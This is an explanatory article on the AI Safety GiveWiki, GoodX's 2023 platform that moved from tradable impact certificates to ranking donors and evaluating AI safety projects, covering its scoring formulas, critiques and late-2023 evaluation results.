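# AI Safety Impact Markets (later the AI Safety GiveWiki): a donor-scoring platform of 2023

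## From tradable impact certificates to a ranking of donors, 2021 to early 2023

The AI Safety GiveWiki was a website that let AI safety projects (research and other work meant to keep advanced AI from causing great harm) ask for small donations, and ranked donors by how well their past picks had turned out. The company behind it, GoodX, described itself in an autumn 2023 overview, *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, as a Delaware public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Dawn Drescher, who also goes by Denis, co-founded the project and wrote many of its public documents from Switzerland. In 2022 she worked on it with Matt Brooks and a colleague who posted as Dony. On her profile on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Drescher asks for investments in the company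 that later convert into shares, in preference to donations.

The site went online in May 2022 as Impact Markets. It later became AI Safety Impact Markets, and in October 2023 the team renamed it the AI Safety GiveWiki, a name that *Regrant up to $600,000 to AI safety projects with GiveWiki* calls more descriptive. The original name reflects GoodX's first plan, which was to build a market where people could buy and sell shares in the good that charitable projects do. GoodX settled on ranking donors after that plan ran into trouble.

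### Paying for good work after the fact

A foundation normally reads a proposal, guesses whether the applicant can carry it out, and pays in advance. Under retroactive funding, it waits until the work is done and pays for what it judges to be good. It no longer has to guess whether the applicant will succeed, but somebody still has to cover the applicant's living expenses in the meantime.

*Certificates of Impact*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, attributes the idea of impact certificates to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Someone who completes a piece of good work can sell a certificate for it, and the buyer may then claim the credit. GoodX focused more on money than on credit. When Drescher and Brooks announced the team's first contest in 2022, they defined a certificate as a right to a share of any retroactive funding the work might later attract.

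They explained it with a story about Alice, who wants to write a scientific paper, Ivan, who invests, and Reto, who buys at the end. The amounts that follow are invented. Alice needs $2,000. Ivan gives it to her and receives half of her certificate. If the paper turns out well, Reto buys the whole certificate for $10,000, and Ivan and Alice get $5,000 each. If it fails, Ivan loses his $2,000. He breaks even when 40% of such bets succeed, so the deal makes sense for him only if he knows something about Alice that puts her chances above that. Reto has never met Alice and would give a stranger like her a 10% chance. Funding such strangers in advance would cost him an average of $20,000 per good paper, not counting the time spent on their applications. Paying $10,000 for a finished paper saves Reto money and earns Ivan a profit. The whole gain comes from Ivan's knowledge of Alice, which Reto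 lacks.

It follows that the scheme has little to offer a project that everyone already expects to succeed. Drescher (2023), in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, drew the line at roughly a 90% chance of success, above which an investor has almost no room for profit. She expected impact markets to suit small, new and speculative projects and to leave the rest of philanthropy alone. (The FAQ carries the date 6 April 2023 but already uses the name GiveWiki. Drescher evidently revised it after the October renaming, and some of its wording may be later than April.)

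### The gap below the large funders

The team also saw the greatest need among small projects. Drescher argued that large funders have to ignore projects below a certain size, because spending $3,000 of staff time on vetting a $3,000 grant doubles its cost. The autumn 2023 overview gives rough figures for the Open Philanthropy Project, a very large foundation that funds AI safety among other causes. The total amount it gives starts to fall for grants under $1 million, and the number of grants also drops for those under $50,000. Some AI safety projects were struggling to raise $2,000. The overview doesn't count these projects, so it is hard to tell how much good work was going unfunded, as opposed to work that funders would have turned down anyway.

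Venture capital firms have a similar problem. They would like to invest the first $100,000 in every company that will become huge, but they can't recognise those companies that early, so they leave the first step to business angels and to the founders' friends and family. The team wanted a charitable counterpart to the angels, and it thought the people already existed. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, had members in 100 countries. But these people mostly didn't know each other, and some knew far more than others. A donor with a demanding, well-paid job might spend a few hours a year deciding where to give. A researcher hears about promising colleagues all day without trying, and somebody who shares a flat with researchers hears much of the same over dinner. The overview estimates that relevant research time differs by a factor of about a thousand.

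The disconnection also made extra work for applicants, who wrote near-identical applications to one funder after another. In the FAQ, Drescher proposed a single public page per project, in any format, with a question-and-answer section that every funder could read.

To estimate how much better a market could do than existing funding, the team multiplied six guesses together. For instance, they guessed that more seed money would contribute a factor of 1 to 20, and investors' access to different social circles a factor of 1 to 10. They concluded that impact markets would probably improve on existing funding by 60 to 11,000 times. Drescher said that she did not greatly trust this estimate, since a product of many factors easily gets large. A simpler reason to distrust it is that every range she lists starts at 1, so the model could not have shown that a market would make things worse. She conceded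 that some factor might really be below 1, and that the model left out rare and very harmful events.

### The objection from harmful gambles

Those harmful events were the main worry about impact markets from the start. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a critique posted in June 2022, described the problem at length and credited Ryan Carey as probably the first to notice it. A certificate for a project that ended in disaster sells for nothing, just like a certificate for a project that had no effect. The owner can therefore lose only what he paid, however much harm the project does to others.

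Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can drift. Let a project have a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 90% chance of doing 500 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 500 = −350,

and nobody who cares about the outcome should start it. But if a later funder will pay full value in the good case, the certificate is worth

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100,

and a profit-minded investor could pay anything up to that. Nobody has to be fooled for this to happen. Every trader may agree that the project is a terrible idea, and the price can still be 100. The critique was most concerned about work on human-made threats to civilisation, AI and virology included, where a well-meant project can spread dangerous information or speed up a race between laboratories.

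The team knew this problem well, and Drescher called it "distribution mismatch". By its own account, the team had spent June 2021 to March 2022 thinking almost entirely about the downsides. Its main remedy was a rule for the final buyers, first called Attributed Impact and later the Impact Attribution Norm, which caps an action's value at what one could reasonably have expected of it beforehand. In the example, a buyer who follows the rule takes the lower of the value expected at the outset (−350) and the lucky outcome (+1,000), and so pays nothing. An investor who anticipates this has no reason to put money in.

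All of this depends on buyers following the rule, and the critique doubted that they would. "Buy impact that you like" is far easier to remember and spread. Anyone with money can become a buyer, however careless, and a certificate's price depends on the most generous buyer who might ever appear, so ten prudent funders do not offset one reckless one. The rule is also hard to apply in hindsight, because a gamble that paid off tends to look like a reasonable bet afterwards.

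The team's contest announcement supports the first of these points. Drescher and Brooks summarized their aim as "Pay for outcomes, not for promises" and put the reference to Attributed Impact under the heading "Other less important details". A commenter named Ofer objected that readers would think funders simply buy results they like, and he recommended excluding posts about AI and biological risks from the contest. Drescher answered that the long explanations got very little engagement and that the team had repeatedly cut the announcement so that people would read it. She restated the rule in full in the comments. If its inventors found the rule too cumbersome for their own announcement, many unconnected funders seem unlikely to follow it.

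Other commenters looked for a fix that didn't depend on the buyers' good judgement. One suggested that everyone involved in a project should post collateral, which a funder could burn if the project did harm. In the example above, the investor would gain 1,000 one time in ten and otherwise lose the deposit, so any deposit over about 111 would make the gamble lose money on average. But somebody would have to set the deposit in advance, which means judging projects in advance, the job the market was supposed to take over. Another proposal, which Drescher liked best, was compulsory insurance, with the insurer paying for the whole harm as trusted evaluators assessed it later. The premium would have to cover an expected loss of 450, far more than the certificate could fetch. Short selling, the usual way to correct overpriced assets, does not help because the certificate isn't overpriced, and anyone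 who sells it short for less than 100 loses money on average.

In its reply to the critique, the team promised a standing working group on safer designs and said it would consult well-known people interested in the idea, including Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. It would finish the contest then running and hold none in July. It also argued that prize contests had long had the same flaw without evident catastrophe, and that anyone with money and a large Twitter following could already reward whatever they liked. This last argument seems weak because it doesn't address the critics' concern that a working market would bring in investors and funders who would otherwise never have dealt in retroactive rewards.

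The critique, which appeared after the site was already online, also included a request that nobody launch an impact market without at least a weak consensus in the effective altruism community.

In the FAQ Drescher still called misuse the team's biggest concern, giving the example of a rich backer of terrorism who copies the platform. But she now described the dangers as mostly "black swan" risks, very harmful but highly unlikely, and was confident that careful moderation could keep them off GoodX's own site, though this would not prevent misuse of copies. A commenter on the EA Forum disputed her assessment, saying that the effort might popularise a mechanism that pays for risky projects in the most dangerous fields, and asked whether the downsides would still be highly unlikely if it became extremely influential. That seems the right question. A site with few users can do little damage,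 but a 60-fold improvement would require a large market, so anyone who counts that benefit also has to count the risks of a market that size.

### Why the team gave up certificates

The summer 2022 contest was the first live test of the platform. People could submit certificates for their EA Forum posts, and the team had about $10,000 to buy shares. *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*, the team's retrospective, reports that most authors accepted the offers for 20% of each certificate. The judges excluded one article because they suspected its effect was slightly negative. The disappointing result was that only 3 of the 20 valid entries were new. The team had expected about 40% to be new, but it had also allowed posts from before the contest, so the rest of the money went to work that people had already done without it.

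For legal reasons the contest had no seed investors, so it had counterparts to Alice and Reto but not to Ivan. Drescher thought the contest had gone wrong because of this. A founder who sells shares at a low price early on shows that she needs the money, while a prize for finished posts gives no such signal. She concluded that seed investment was crucial. The same document briefly mentions that the team was considering focusing on services for donors first.

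By the time of the FAQ the certificates were an archive on the site, and Drescher gave three reasons for having dropped them.

Project founders did not want to issue impact certificates. They had to describe their plans in some detail, name every contributor, and commit to never selling an overlapping certificate. Few would do this without a fairly strong promise of money at the end, and hardly any funder was willing to make that promise.

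Securities law was the second reason. Drescher had seen the problem early, and her proposal *Impact certificates on a blockchain* applied the US federal test for a security: an investment of money, in a common enterprise, with an expectation of profit, from the efforts of others. Ivan's stake in Alice's paper seems to meet all four conditions. At that point she had about $4,000 a year for legal costs. In the FAQ she estimated that a solution for the United States alone could easily cost more than $100,000 in legal fees and might still fail. Even if it succeeded, only accredited investors, in practice mostly wealthy people, could have traded, and GoodX could not have helped them find each other without facing the rules for broker-dealers.

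After several months of outreach and talks at several conferences, the team had interested two funders, one of them the blogger Scott Alexander. Both lost most of their money in November 2022, when the Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose philanthropic fund it was. The Future Fund's regranting programme had also recommended an investment in GoodX.

The shortage of funders was probably the most damaging of the three. With a few committed buyers, founders would have had a reason to do the paperwork, and the legal bill might have been worth paying. Drescher herself made the point about paperwork. She added that certificates would have traded too thinly in any case, since even the most successful projects would rarely be worth more than $1 million to $10 million in total. The funding site Manifund, which tried impact markets in parallel, later similarly concluded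 in *What happened to impact markets* that the method wasn't worth the complication at small scale. Drescher did not list the danger of harmful gambles among her reasons, though the team had spent most of a year on it.

That left a list of projects, which could describe themselves however they liked, and a score for each donor based on early support for projects that evaluators later rated well. Nobody could sell anything for dollars, and donors could win money only if a funder chose to offer prizes to those at the top of the ranking. Drescher compared the score to the value of certificate shares that their owner has retired and can no longer sell, though she thought the comparison would probably confuse people. The change also brought the platform closer to something its critics had approved of. Their June 2022 critique expressly exempted schemes that only divide credit among a project's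 contributors, and they said they favoured experiments with them. But prizes for top donors would bring back some of the old incentive to gamble, and Drescher still hoped to introduce an impact credit, at first as play money and eventually, if the law allowed, for sale.

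## How donors and projects were scored

To list a project in 2023, a person needed a title, a link to a page where people could send money, and any proposal they had already written. Drescher estimated that this would take five minutes in *A Fresh FAQ on Impact Markets*, the version of her FAQ on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers read. The team checked every new project and removed any that looked harmful. It also kept projects without a payment link out of the default list, because it wanted to rank only those that were raising money. Lightcone Infrastructure, the company that runs LessWrong, was left off the default list because the team couldn't find a page where it asked for donations.

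Ivan would then have sent Alice his $2,000 directly, since the platform never handled the money. Afterwards he could register the gift by entering its date, the amount and, if he liked, whose recommendation he had followed. Alice had a chance to correct him. Drescher and Colbourn (2023), in *Play Regrantor*, told donors that the charity had to confirm each entry. By October the site notified the charity instead and let it veto false ones. (Greg Colbourn was among the platform's biggest donors.)

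Every project had an end date, which its creator could move if the work took longer than planned. After that date, Alice could ask for an evaluation, and the evaluators would look at her artifacts, in this case the paper. Drescher did not expect them to do deep research. For a book, they mainly had to check whether it existed and whether somebody had put effort into it. To score it, they were to imagine that the book did not exist and decide how much they would pay to have it written. For a harmful project, they were to imagine a fairy who could undo it and decide how much they would pay her. Drescher warned that whole organisations would be scored too low, because evaluators can't see most of what an organisation does or what it will do later.

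### The donor score

The evaluation then fed into Ivan's donor score. For each project the platform worked out his share of the contribution, multiplied it by the project's rating, and added up the results:

donor score = (share of project 1 × rating of project 1) + (share of project 2 × rating of project 2) + …

A donor's share was larger if they gave earlier and, in the standard version, if they gave more. Timing was judged only by the order of the gifts, so the second donor got the same credit whether they gave a day or a year after the first.

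*AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)* reproduces an example from Drescher's talks. Two fictional projects, Antiviral Algae and Rainwater Refinement, have three donors each. The evaluators give Antiviral Algae a score of 200 and Rainwater Refinement 100. Ash ranks first and Alex second. The example doesn't give the shares, so those in this table are invented.

| Donor | Project | Gift | Share (invented) | Rating | Donor score |
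|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Antiviral Algae | largest | 0.45 | 200 | 90 |
| Alex | Antiviral Algae | earliest | 0.35 | 200 | 70 |
| River | Rainwater Refinement | largest | 0.45 | 100 | 45 |
| Avery | Antiviral Algae | middle | 0.20 | 200 | 40 |
| Ryan | Rainwater Refinement | earliest | 0.35 | 100 | 35 |
| Rowan | Rainwater Refinement | middle | 0.20 | 100 | 20 |

If both projects divide the credit the same way, Ash and Alex take the top two places whenever the largest gift earns more credit than the earliest but less than twice as much, so readers can infer little about the real weights from the example. Nobody in it gives to two projects, but doing so would have raised a donor's score. If Avery had also made the earliest gift to Rainwater Refinement, in Ryan's place, Avery's scores from the two projects would have added up to 75, enough to overtake Alex.

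Because a donor's score is a total, it does not measure how often the donor is right. Unsuccessful projects do not lower the score, so a donor who backs a hundred projects, of which ten succeed, scores the same as one who makes the same gifts to only those ten.

Harmful projects are a partial exception. The fairy question suggests that a project's rating could fall below zero, in which case Ivan would lose points for having backed it. That would be an improvement on certificates, whose price can't fall below zero. But Ivan decides which of his gifts to register. In 2023 donors could still import gifts from any earlier year, so he could have kept a doubtful one off the site until he saw how the project turned out. Drescher and Colbourn planned to eventually restrict imports to gifts from the past month, which would have given him less time to wait.

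The formula also ignored how much money a project needed. It discounted later gifts at the same rate whether the project was trying to raise $5,000 or $5 million. Drescher experimented with a funding goal of around $100,000 per project, beyond which the discount became ten times sharper, and found that it made too little difference to justify the added complexity. She also described a problem with the data in the comments on *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023*, the team's recommendations for that year's giving season. The platform never had a complete list of anybody's donations, so a project with badly kept records would have seemed short of money, and donors would have earned extra points for supporting it.

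### From donor scores to recommendations

Donor scores rated past giving. To recommend projects that still needed money, the platform gave each one a support score based on the size of the gifts it had received, how early they came, and the scores of the donors who gave them. *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* summarizes this as "Project credits → donor scores → project support." Project credits are the wiki credits, the points that evaluators divided among projects in late 2023. A good rating for Alice's paper therefore raised Ivan's donor score, which in turn raised the support score of every project he had backed.

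Donors could sort projects by support and filter them by tag, or they could pick a highly ranked donor who shared their values and copy that person's choices. Drescher advised charities to consider donors' interests as well as their rank. An animal rights project, for example, might gain more from an eighth-ranked donor who specialised in animals than from a top-ranked AI specialist.

Drescher assumed that wealth is distributed far more unequally than expertise, so she based each donor's influence only on their position in the ranking. Each step down the list reduced influence by one unit. If she had used the raw donor score instead, the richest donors would have dominated. At the end of 2023, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, topped the complete ranking, followed by Open Philanthropy and the defunct Future Fund.

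If three donors had scores of 10,000, 100 and 90, weighting them by score would give the first 98% of the influence. Weighting them by position would give them weights of 3, 2 and 1, so the first would have half. The ranking had 92 donors at the time, so weighting by position would make the first donor count for only about 1% more than the second, however far apart their scores were.

Wealth still mattered because large gifts helped donors climb the ranking, and the size of each gift counted again in the support score.

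If a single donor had more than 90% of the influence on a project's support score, the platform ignored that donor. Drescher didn't want anyone to have that much power, and she thought such projects usually had too few registered donations for a meaningful score.

In the December 2023 ranking, the top 22 projects had support scores between 186 and 213, and then the scores dropped steeply. A LessWrong reader asked whether a particular donor had given to all 22 and to none of the rest. Drescher had gone through the projects around the drop and thought the 90% rule was responsible. Many projects further down had a gift from a highly ranked donor and almost nothing else on record, so that donor did not count toward their scores.

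A small gift can sharply raise a project's score. For example, if a project has 180 points of support from one large foundation and 15 from a small donor, the foundation's share is 92% (180 of 195). The platform therefore excludes the foundation's points, and the project scores 15. If a third donor then registers a gift worth 10 points, the foundation's share falls to 88% (180 of 205). The platform counts the foundation's points again, and the score rises to 205, although the project is no better than before.

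As Drescher explained, a low score therefore often meant only that few people had registered their donations. The most useful thing a project just below the step could do was persuade one more existing donor to spend a minute registering theirs. This suited the team, which badly wanted the data, but it makes the gap between the 22nd and 23rd places a poor guide to where to give.

### The lucky donor

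The team also worried that the scores would concentrate influence in a few people, when the platform was meant to spread it. Drescher's example in the FAQ was the first donation to Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, a line of research on how distant agents might cooperate without contact. She considers that work extremely valuable. If its first donor had also given a substantial sum, the formula would have given them an enormous score for a single correct guess. In another made-up example, a share of 0.9 in a project rated 5,000 would be worth 4,500 points, fifty times Ash's score. It might take other donors years to catch up. The rank weighting shrinks that lead to a single step but leaves the lucky donor in first place.

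The team was testing two variants of the score to prevent this. One ignored the size of a donation and counted only how early it came. This variant seems easy to exploit, since a donor could send a few dollars to every new project and be first each time. Every project has a first donation, so being first is also less remarkable than being first with a lot of money. The standard score included the amount because it is a rough sign of how confident the donor was.

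The other variant counted only donations from the past year, so an old success would stop counting. But if a project took more than a year to finish, early donations to it could drop out of the window before evaluators had seen the result, and the donors would then get no credit for them. Drescher thought the whole problem unlikely and said the team would keep monitoring it.

### Scores first, then play money, then dollars

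In May 2023 Linda Linsefors, a commenter on the EA Forum, asked whether the platform was still an impact market, because it looked to her like a fundraising site. Drescher answered that the term was open to interpretation. She compared the platform to Metaculus, a forecasting site that prefers to call itself a prediction aggregator, and suggested that hers might for now be an "impact aggregator". The team had kept "market" in the name because it expected the platform to become one, and didn't want to drop the word only to bring it back a year later. The team dropped the word that October. Drescher also described three phases in her answer.

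The first phase was the scoring system. Any prize for a top donor could be cash or a budget to pass on to other projects. A funder who disagreed with the evaluators could rate the projects personally, and the team would calculate a separate donor ranking from those ratings. Drescher hoped that a substantial number of people would one day work full-time at giving small sums wisely and winning back several times what they gave, though she acknowledged that this was not possible in early 2023.

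The second phase was to begin once the site had about 100 monthly active users. High-scoring donors would receive the play-money impact credits and could transfer them within the platform, mainly to act as evaluators themselves. In the first phase, whoever put up the prizes decided what donors had an incentive to look for, and Drescher wanted to hand this power gradually to donors with good records. A good forecaster may have bad values, so the original evaluators would stay on to stop amoral donors from taking over. The plan does not resolve what happens if top donors evaluate projects they have backed, when their own rank would depend on the ratings.

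In the third phase, people could sell the credits for dollars, as companies already do with carbon credits. A government could make a standing offer to buy them at a fixed price. Purely profit-seeking investors would then look for promising charitable projects, fund them early, earn credits if the evaluators were impressed, and sell the credits to the government. All credits would be interchangeable and could trade in one large market, whereas each certificate would have needed its own buyers. Drescher thought this might also help when funders promise rewards and then vanish, because the price of credits would fall and other funders could buy them cheaply. She placed this phase in the distant future because it required solving the legal problems of creating a new commodity. It would also bring back the profit-seeking investors who had worried critics in 2022.

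### The dispute over whether anyone can judge the work

All three phases depend on the evaluators. If their ratings mean little, a donor's record and the recommendations based on it also mean little. A LessWrong commenter made this point under *AI Safety Impact Markets*, the copy of the team's overview on that site. The commenter was an AI safety researcher who had started out on personal savings, had later received small grants, and was working with MATS, a training programme for such researchers.

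The critic doubted that evaluators could score technical alignment research, which tries to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The critic thought the most important work in this field is new, non-obvious and brings a solution closer, and that nobody can reliably recognise it. Even two weeks of Paul Christiano's time on each project would not, in the critic's view, produce reliable feedback. Waiting until a project is over would help a little, but evaluators would still be comparing an early guess with a slightly better-informed one. The critic expected such a system to appear to work, because "we'll be measuring our guesses against our guesses" and finding that they agree.

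The critic also thought the system would favour work whose value is easy to show. Existing funders already reward steady research that reliably produces papers. A researcher attempting a leap beyond what anyone understands may have nothing to show an evaluator for years, and a second funding system with the same preference would not help. The critic conceded that a market might judge campaigns for a pause in AI development tolerably well, since these campaigns, though messy, happen in a fairly well understood setting. The critic also conceded that a small platform would probably do more good than harm, but expected trouble if it grew, and nearly all of the hoped-for benefit depended on growth.

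Drescher replied that her evaluators would do about as well as existing funders, who also rely on what they can see. If a researcher is good at mentioning the right idea to the right person at a conference, Open Philanthropy can't take that into account either, and the researcher may not even know it.

She also disputed that the platform would draw people away from better research. The people she knew in the field were living on savings, small grants or help from friends. A little extra money would let them carry on for another quarter; otherwise most would go back to jobs in industry. The sums were also too small to change anyone's plans. Interested donors had named budgets totalling $391,000. If they gave a tenth of that to about fifty projects, the average project would get about $780. This was barely enough to get people to paste in an existing proposal, and Drescher had sometimes done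 it for them.

The critic answered that the platform should be compared with other systems one could build with similar resources, because being better than no system was too low a bar. The critic also disagreed with Drescher's suggestion that researchers could make their work easier to judge through small, easy changes, arguing that the most important projects are hard to assess because they go beyond what people currently understand, and that a feedback survey wouldn't change this.

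Drescher conceded much of the criticism. She was, if anything, more pessimistic than the critic about measuring impact, and thought expected value might be undefined even in principle. But she was more optimistic about how much one learns by waiting, and suggested that this might be the real disagreement. She also thought a track record could eventually help unusual work. A researcher might first build a reputation on projects that others can follow and that early donors draw attention to, then raise money for something nobody understands yet.

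The FAQ's argument about the value of waiting helps to separate the uncertainty about whether the author of a planned book will finish it from the uncertainty about how much good it will do if finished. Once the book exists, only the second uncertainty remains, and it may be as large as before. If the book could turn out either very good or very bad, the distance between those extremes has not changed.

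This seems to me to leave each side right about one part.

Evaluators can tell whether Alice finished her paper, and Ivan's knowledge of her is mostly of that kind, so a donor score can identify people who are good at predicting who will finish their work. But rating one project 200 and another 100 also means judging how much each was worth, and the critic's objection to such numbers still applies to technical research.

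Another commenter proposed rating each artifact on several scales, such as one for reducing the risk of human extinction and one for reducing the risk of vast suffering, and giving donors a separate score for each. The commenter noted that answers to open philosophical questions could change an artifact's value by many orders of magnitude. Separate scales would avoid averaging out disagreements about values, but someone would still have to guess the ratings on each scale. *Impact Markets Made Concrete*, a later demonstration from Manifund, uses no evaluators and ranks donors by the valuations implied by later funding rounds, so earlier donors are measured against the judgement of later ones.

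## The projects listed and the evaluation of late 2023

The number of projects on the site more than doubled during 2023. *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)* gives an earlier count of 46. When *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* appeared on 11 November, 106 projects were publicly visible and raising money.

A project could be anything from a single paper to a whole institute. The list included two podcasts on AI risk, the AI X-risk Research Podcast and The Inside View; AI Safety Events, which had run social gatherings at a large machine learning conference; and the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, better known as the EA Hotel, which houses people while they study or do unpaid work. It also included the Campaign for AI Safety, which wanted a pause in AI development, and established university institutes such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The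 team marketed the site to the AI safety field but did not exclude projects in other fields, and the list also included Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates.

In the comments on *AI Safety Impact Markets*, Drescher said that she had posted several of these projects herself and then handed them over to their owners' accounts. According to *Regrant up to $600,000 to AI safety projects with GiveWiki*, she also offered to create a hidden project if a donor wanted to register a gift to a charity that had never signed up. The team had tried to contact every notable AI safety project, and Drescher supposed that the missing ones hadn't heard of the site, didn't want money from the public or preferred a low profile.

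Greg Colbourn supported the pause campaigns and used the site specifically to find such projects. Drescher mentioned him when her LessWrong critic worried that the platform would favour work whose value is easy to show. Evaluators can confirm from photographs and newspaper reports that a protest took place, but they can hardly tell whether it changed anybody's mind. Drescher said the site had so far encouraged such work, though "a bit randomly", because one big donor happened to like new funding methods.

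### The third evaluation round

The team had evaluated projects twice before, with three evaluators who could settle their differences on a call. For the third round, in autumn 2023, Drescher recruited ten evaluators, including Linda Linsefors. Drescher, Matt Brooks and their colleague Frankie Parise may also have helped. Some of the ten never found time to take part, but Drescher published all the names so that readers could not work out who had said what. As a result, nobody outside the team knows whose judgements the results include.

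One of the ten was Konrad Seifert, who co-founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva. *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021) presented the institute to the effective altruism community. The institute was itself up for evaluation. The instructions mention recusals, so the team had evidently considered such conflicts.

A project qualified for the round if it had signed up, was accepting donations and had a small budget, which the team roughly estimated as five figures or the lower six figures a year. Evaluators looked mostly at work from 2023 and considered older work only if a project had produced too little that year.

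Drescher prepared two methods in case one failed. In the first, evaluators scored single outputs, such as a paper or a hackathon, for quality and for impact. People use rating scales differently, so she had all the evaluators score the same video, an episode of The Inside View called *AI Takeover Does Not Mean What You Think It Means*. She then scaled each evaluator's other scores up or down based on their score for the video.

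This method failed because too little work went into scoring. After eight weeks, ten outputs had been scored more than once and only two more than twice. AI Safety Support and AI Safety Events were far ahead of everyone else, but each position was based on the judgment of one or two people. Drescher attributed most of their lead to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of many noisy estimates to be too high.

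The errors in these scores could be large. For example, one evaluator, relying on an existing model of such events, judged a single social evening at the 2022 conference about 300 times as valuable as the reference video. The same evaluator rated an unconference there (a meeting whose participants set the programme) even higher.

### Dividing a thousand credits

The team therefore fell back on the second method. Each evaluator received an imaginary budget of 1,000 wiki credits and divided it among whole projects in proportion to their past impact. Under the instructions, evaluators were to treat a project's last credit as worth the same as its first, ignore the work's difficulty and cost, and consider whether somebody else would have produced much the same thing anyway.

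The evaluators were also to judge each project by the value it could have been expected to have beforehand, so that a bad project would not score well for having been "unpredictably lucky". This is the main idea of Attributed Impact, the rule the team had once hoped certificate buyers would follow. The rule was easier to apply here because Drescher could give it to about a dozen people in writing, but the evaluators still had to work out in hindsight what had been foreseeable.

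To combine the answers, the team averaged each project's credits and multiplied the average by the number of evaluators, so that recusals would not lower a project's total. For example, if two evaluators gave a project 100 credits each and a third recused themselves, a plain sum would be 200, but this method gives 300, as if the third had also given 100. The team then rescaled the results.

FAR AI, a research organisation that works on making AI systems more robust and on learning from human preferences, came first with 1,768 credits, about a sixth of the total. AI Safety Events followed with 1,457 and the EA Hotel with 842. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was 21st and last with 96. The 21 totals add up to 10,856, which would fit roughly eleven evaluators with 1,000 credits each, though Drescher doesn't give the number of evaluators.

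The two methods produced very different valuations of the same people's work. One evaluator had valued one evening of AI Safety Events at 300 times one video from The Inside View. In credits, all of AI Safety Events was worth about three times all of The Inside View. The comparison is loose because the channel had other videos, but such a wide gap suggests that the way the question was asked greatly affected the result.

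Dividing a fixed budget also left evaluators no obvious way to mark a project as harmful, as they could have done in answering Drescher's earlier question about the fairy. The lowest rating they could give was apparently no credits, and critics had objected to the same lower limit of zero in impact certificates.

The evaluators' comments included reservations even about the winner, FAR AI. One evaluator worried that its paper on teaching models to write better code might have done harm by making AI more capable. Its paper on training language models with human preferences was better received, despite a concern that large laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic might have published much the same thing anyway.

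Other comments concerned benefits that are hard to document. One evaluator admitted that the EA Hotel's direct outputs were not especially impressive but thought its indirect ones were very good. One commenter reported being more productive day to day because they knew "there is a backup option for a place to live". This is evidence of a benefit that a list of publications would not show, though it comes from a possible future guest. The hotel may also have gained from being well known among the sort of people who evaluate AI safety projects.

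Drescher noticed something similar with the podcasts. An interview with Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment work, was popular with the evaluators, and she suspected this was because most of them had already watched it.

The evaluators' comments on the most speculative work were more favorable than the credits they gave it. QACI is a mathematical proposal by the group Orthogonal for a goal that would be safe to give to a very powerful AI. One evaluator thought it was very unlikely to work but would be highly valuable if it did. The write-up was also very hard to read. QACI received 158 credits and came 16th. An evaluator who takes a small chance of a huge benefit at face value could have given it almost any number of credits.

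### What the ranking was supposed to mean

About an hour after the November post appeared, Caleb Parikh, writing as calebp, replied that he felt "very confused" about how the team had made the ranking, what it meant and how far it should change his mind. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023) introduces Parikh as the project lead of EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds. Someone in that position would be among the outsiders most likely to understand the method.

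He asked whether the published comments fairly explained each project's score. For AI Safety Support, for example, the post mentioned only a useful Slack workspace and a page of links that was the best available but out of date. The post gives some reason to doubt that the comments did so. Most of them came from the abandoned scoring of single outputs, while the credits were for whole projects, and an evaluator could award credits without writing anything.

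Drescher advised him not to focus too much on the credits. She said that the ranking had to "bottom out somewhere" and that the credits were there to give donors a track record. She said the list of recommendations was better understood as a measure of how strongly donors with good records endorsed a project.

She also stressed that the credits were retrospective. They didn't indicate what another dollar would achieve, which a donor in November would have wanted to know. Ideally she would have used something like the S-Process, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, in which evaluators draw curves showing how the value of extra money declines as a project receives more.

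The credits ignored costs because Drescher had no cost data and thought that counting costs would punish donors twice. Suppose that two projects have 500 credits each, and that one raised $10,000 and the other $100,000. A $1,000 gift is 10% of the first project's funding and 1% of the second's, so, leaving timing aside, it earns the donor about 50 points from the first or 5 from the second. Costs therefore affect donor scores, provided that the donation records are fairly complete. They don't affect the table of credits, so a reader who uses that table to judge value for money will be misled.

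Parikh then asked whether the results meant that FAR AI and AI Safety Events had been about equally impactful over the past year. Drescher said yes, except that the evaluators had judged AI Safety Events on its events from 2022, because it had paused its work in early 2023. She reminded him that this concerned only the evaluation, not the recommendations.

### From credits to recommendations

The November post recommended 18 projects, all with support scores above 200. FAR AI and the Simon Institute shared first place with 213 points. Five projects had 212, and Drescher warned that differences this small probably meant nothing. Some of the projects placed very differently in the two rankings:

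| Project | Place by credits | Credits | Support score in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | 1 | 1,768 | 213 |
| AI Safety Events | 2 | 1,457 | not recommended |
| EA Hotel | 3 | 842 | over 200 |
| AI Safety Support | 4 | 695 | 212 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | 607 | not recommended |
| Simon Institute | 9 | 490 | 213 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 21 | 96 | over 200 |
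| Alignment Research Center | no credits listed | – | 212 |

Nine of the 18 recommended projects do not appear in the credit table. One of them is the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to align future AI systems with human interests. Its budget was probably too large for the round. The recommended list also included the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, to which the evaluators had given the fewest credits.

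This could happen because a project's credits affected its own support score only indirectly, by raising its donors' scores, which in turn raised the support scores of everything they had funded. A project that the evaluators had never looked at could do very well if donors with high scores had given to it. Projects the evaluators admired got nothing if their donors were not on record. Drescher said that she had left out AI Safety Events for this reason, and she asked its past supporters to register their gifts.

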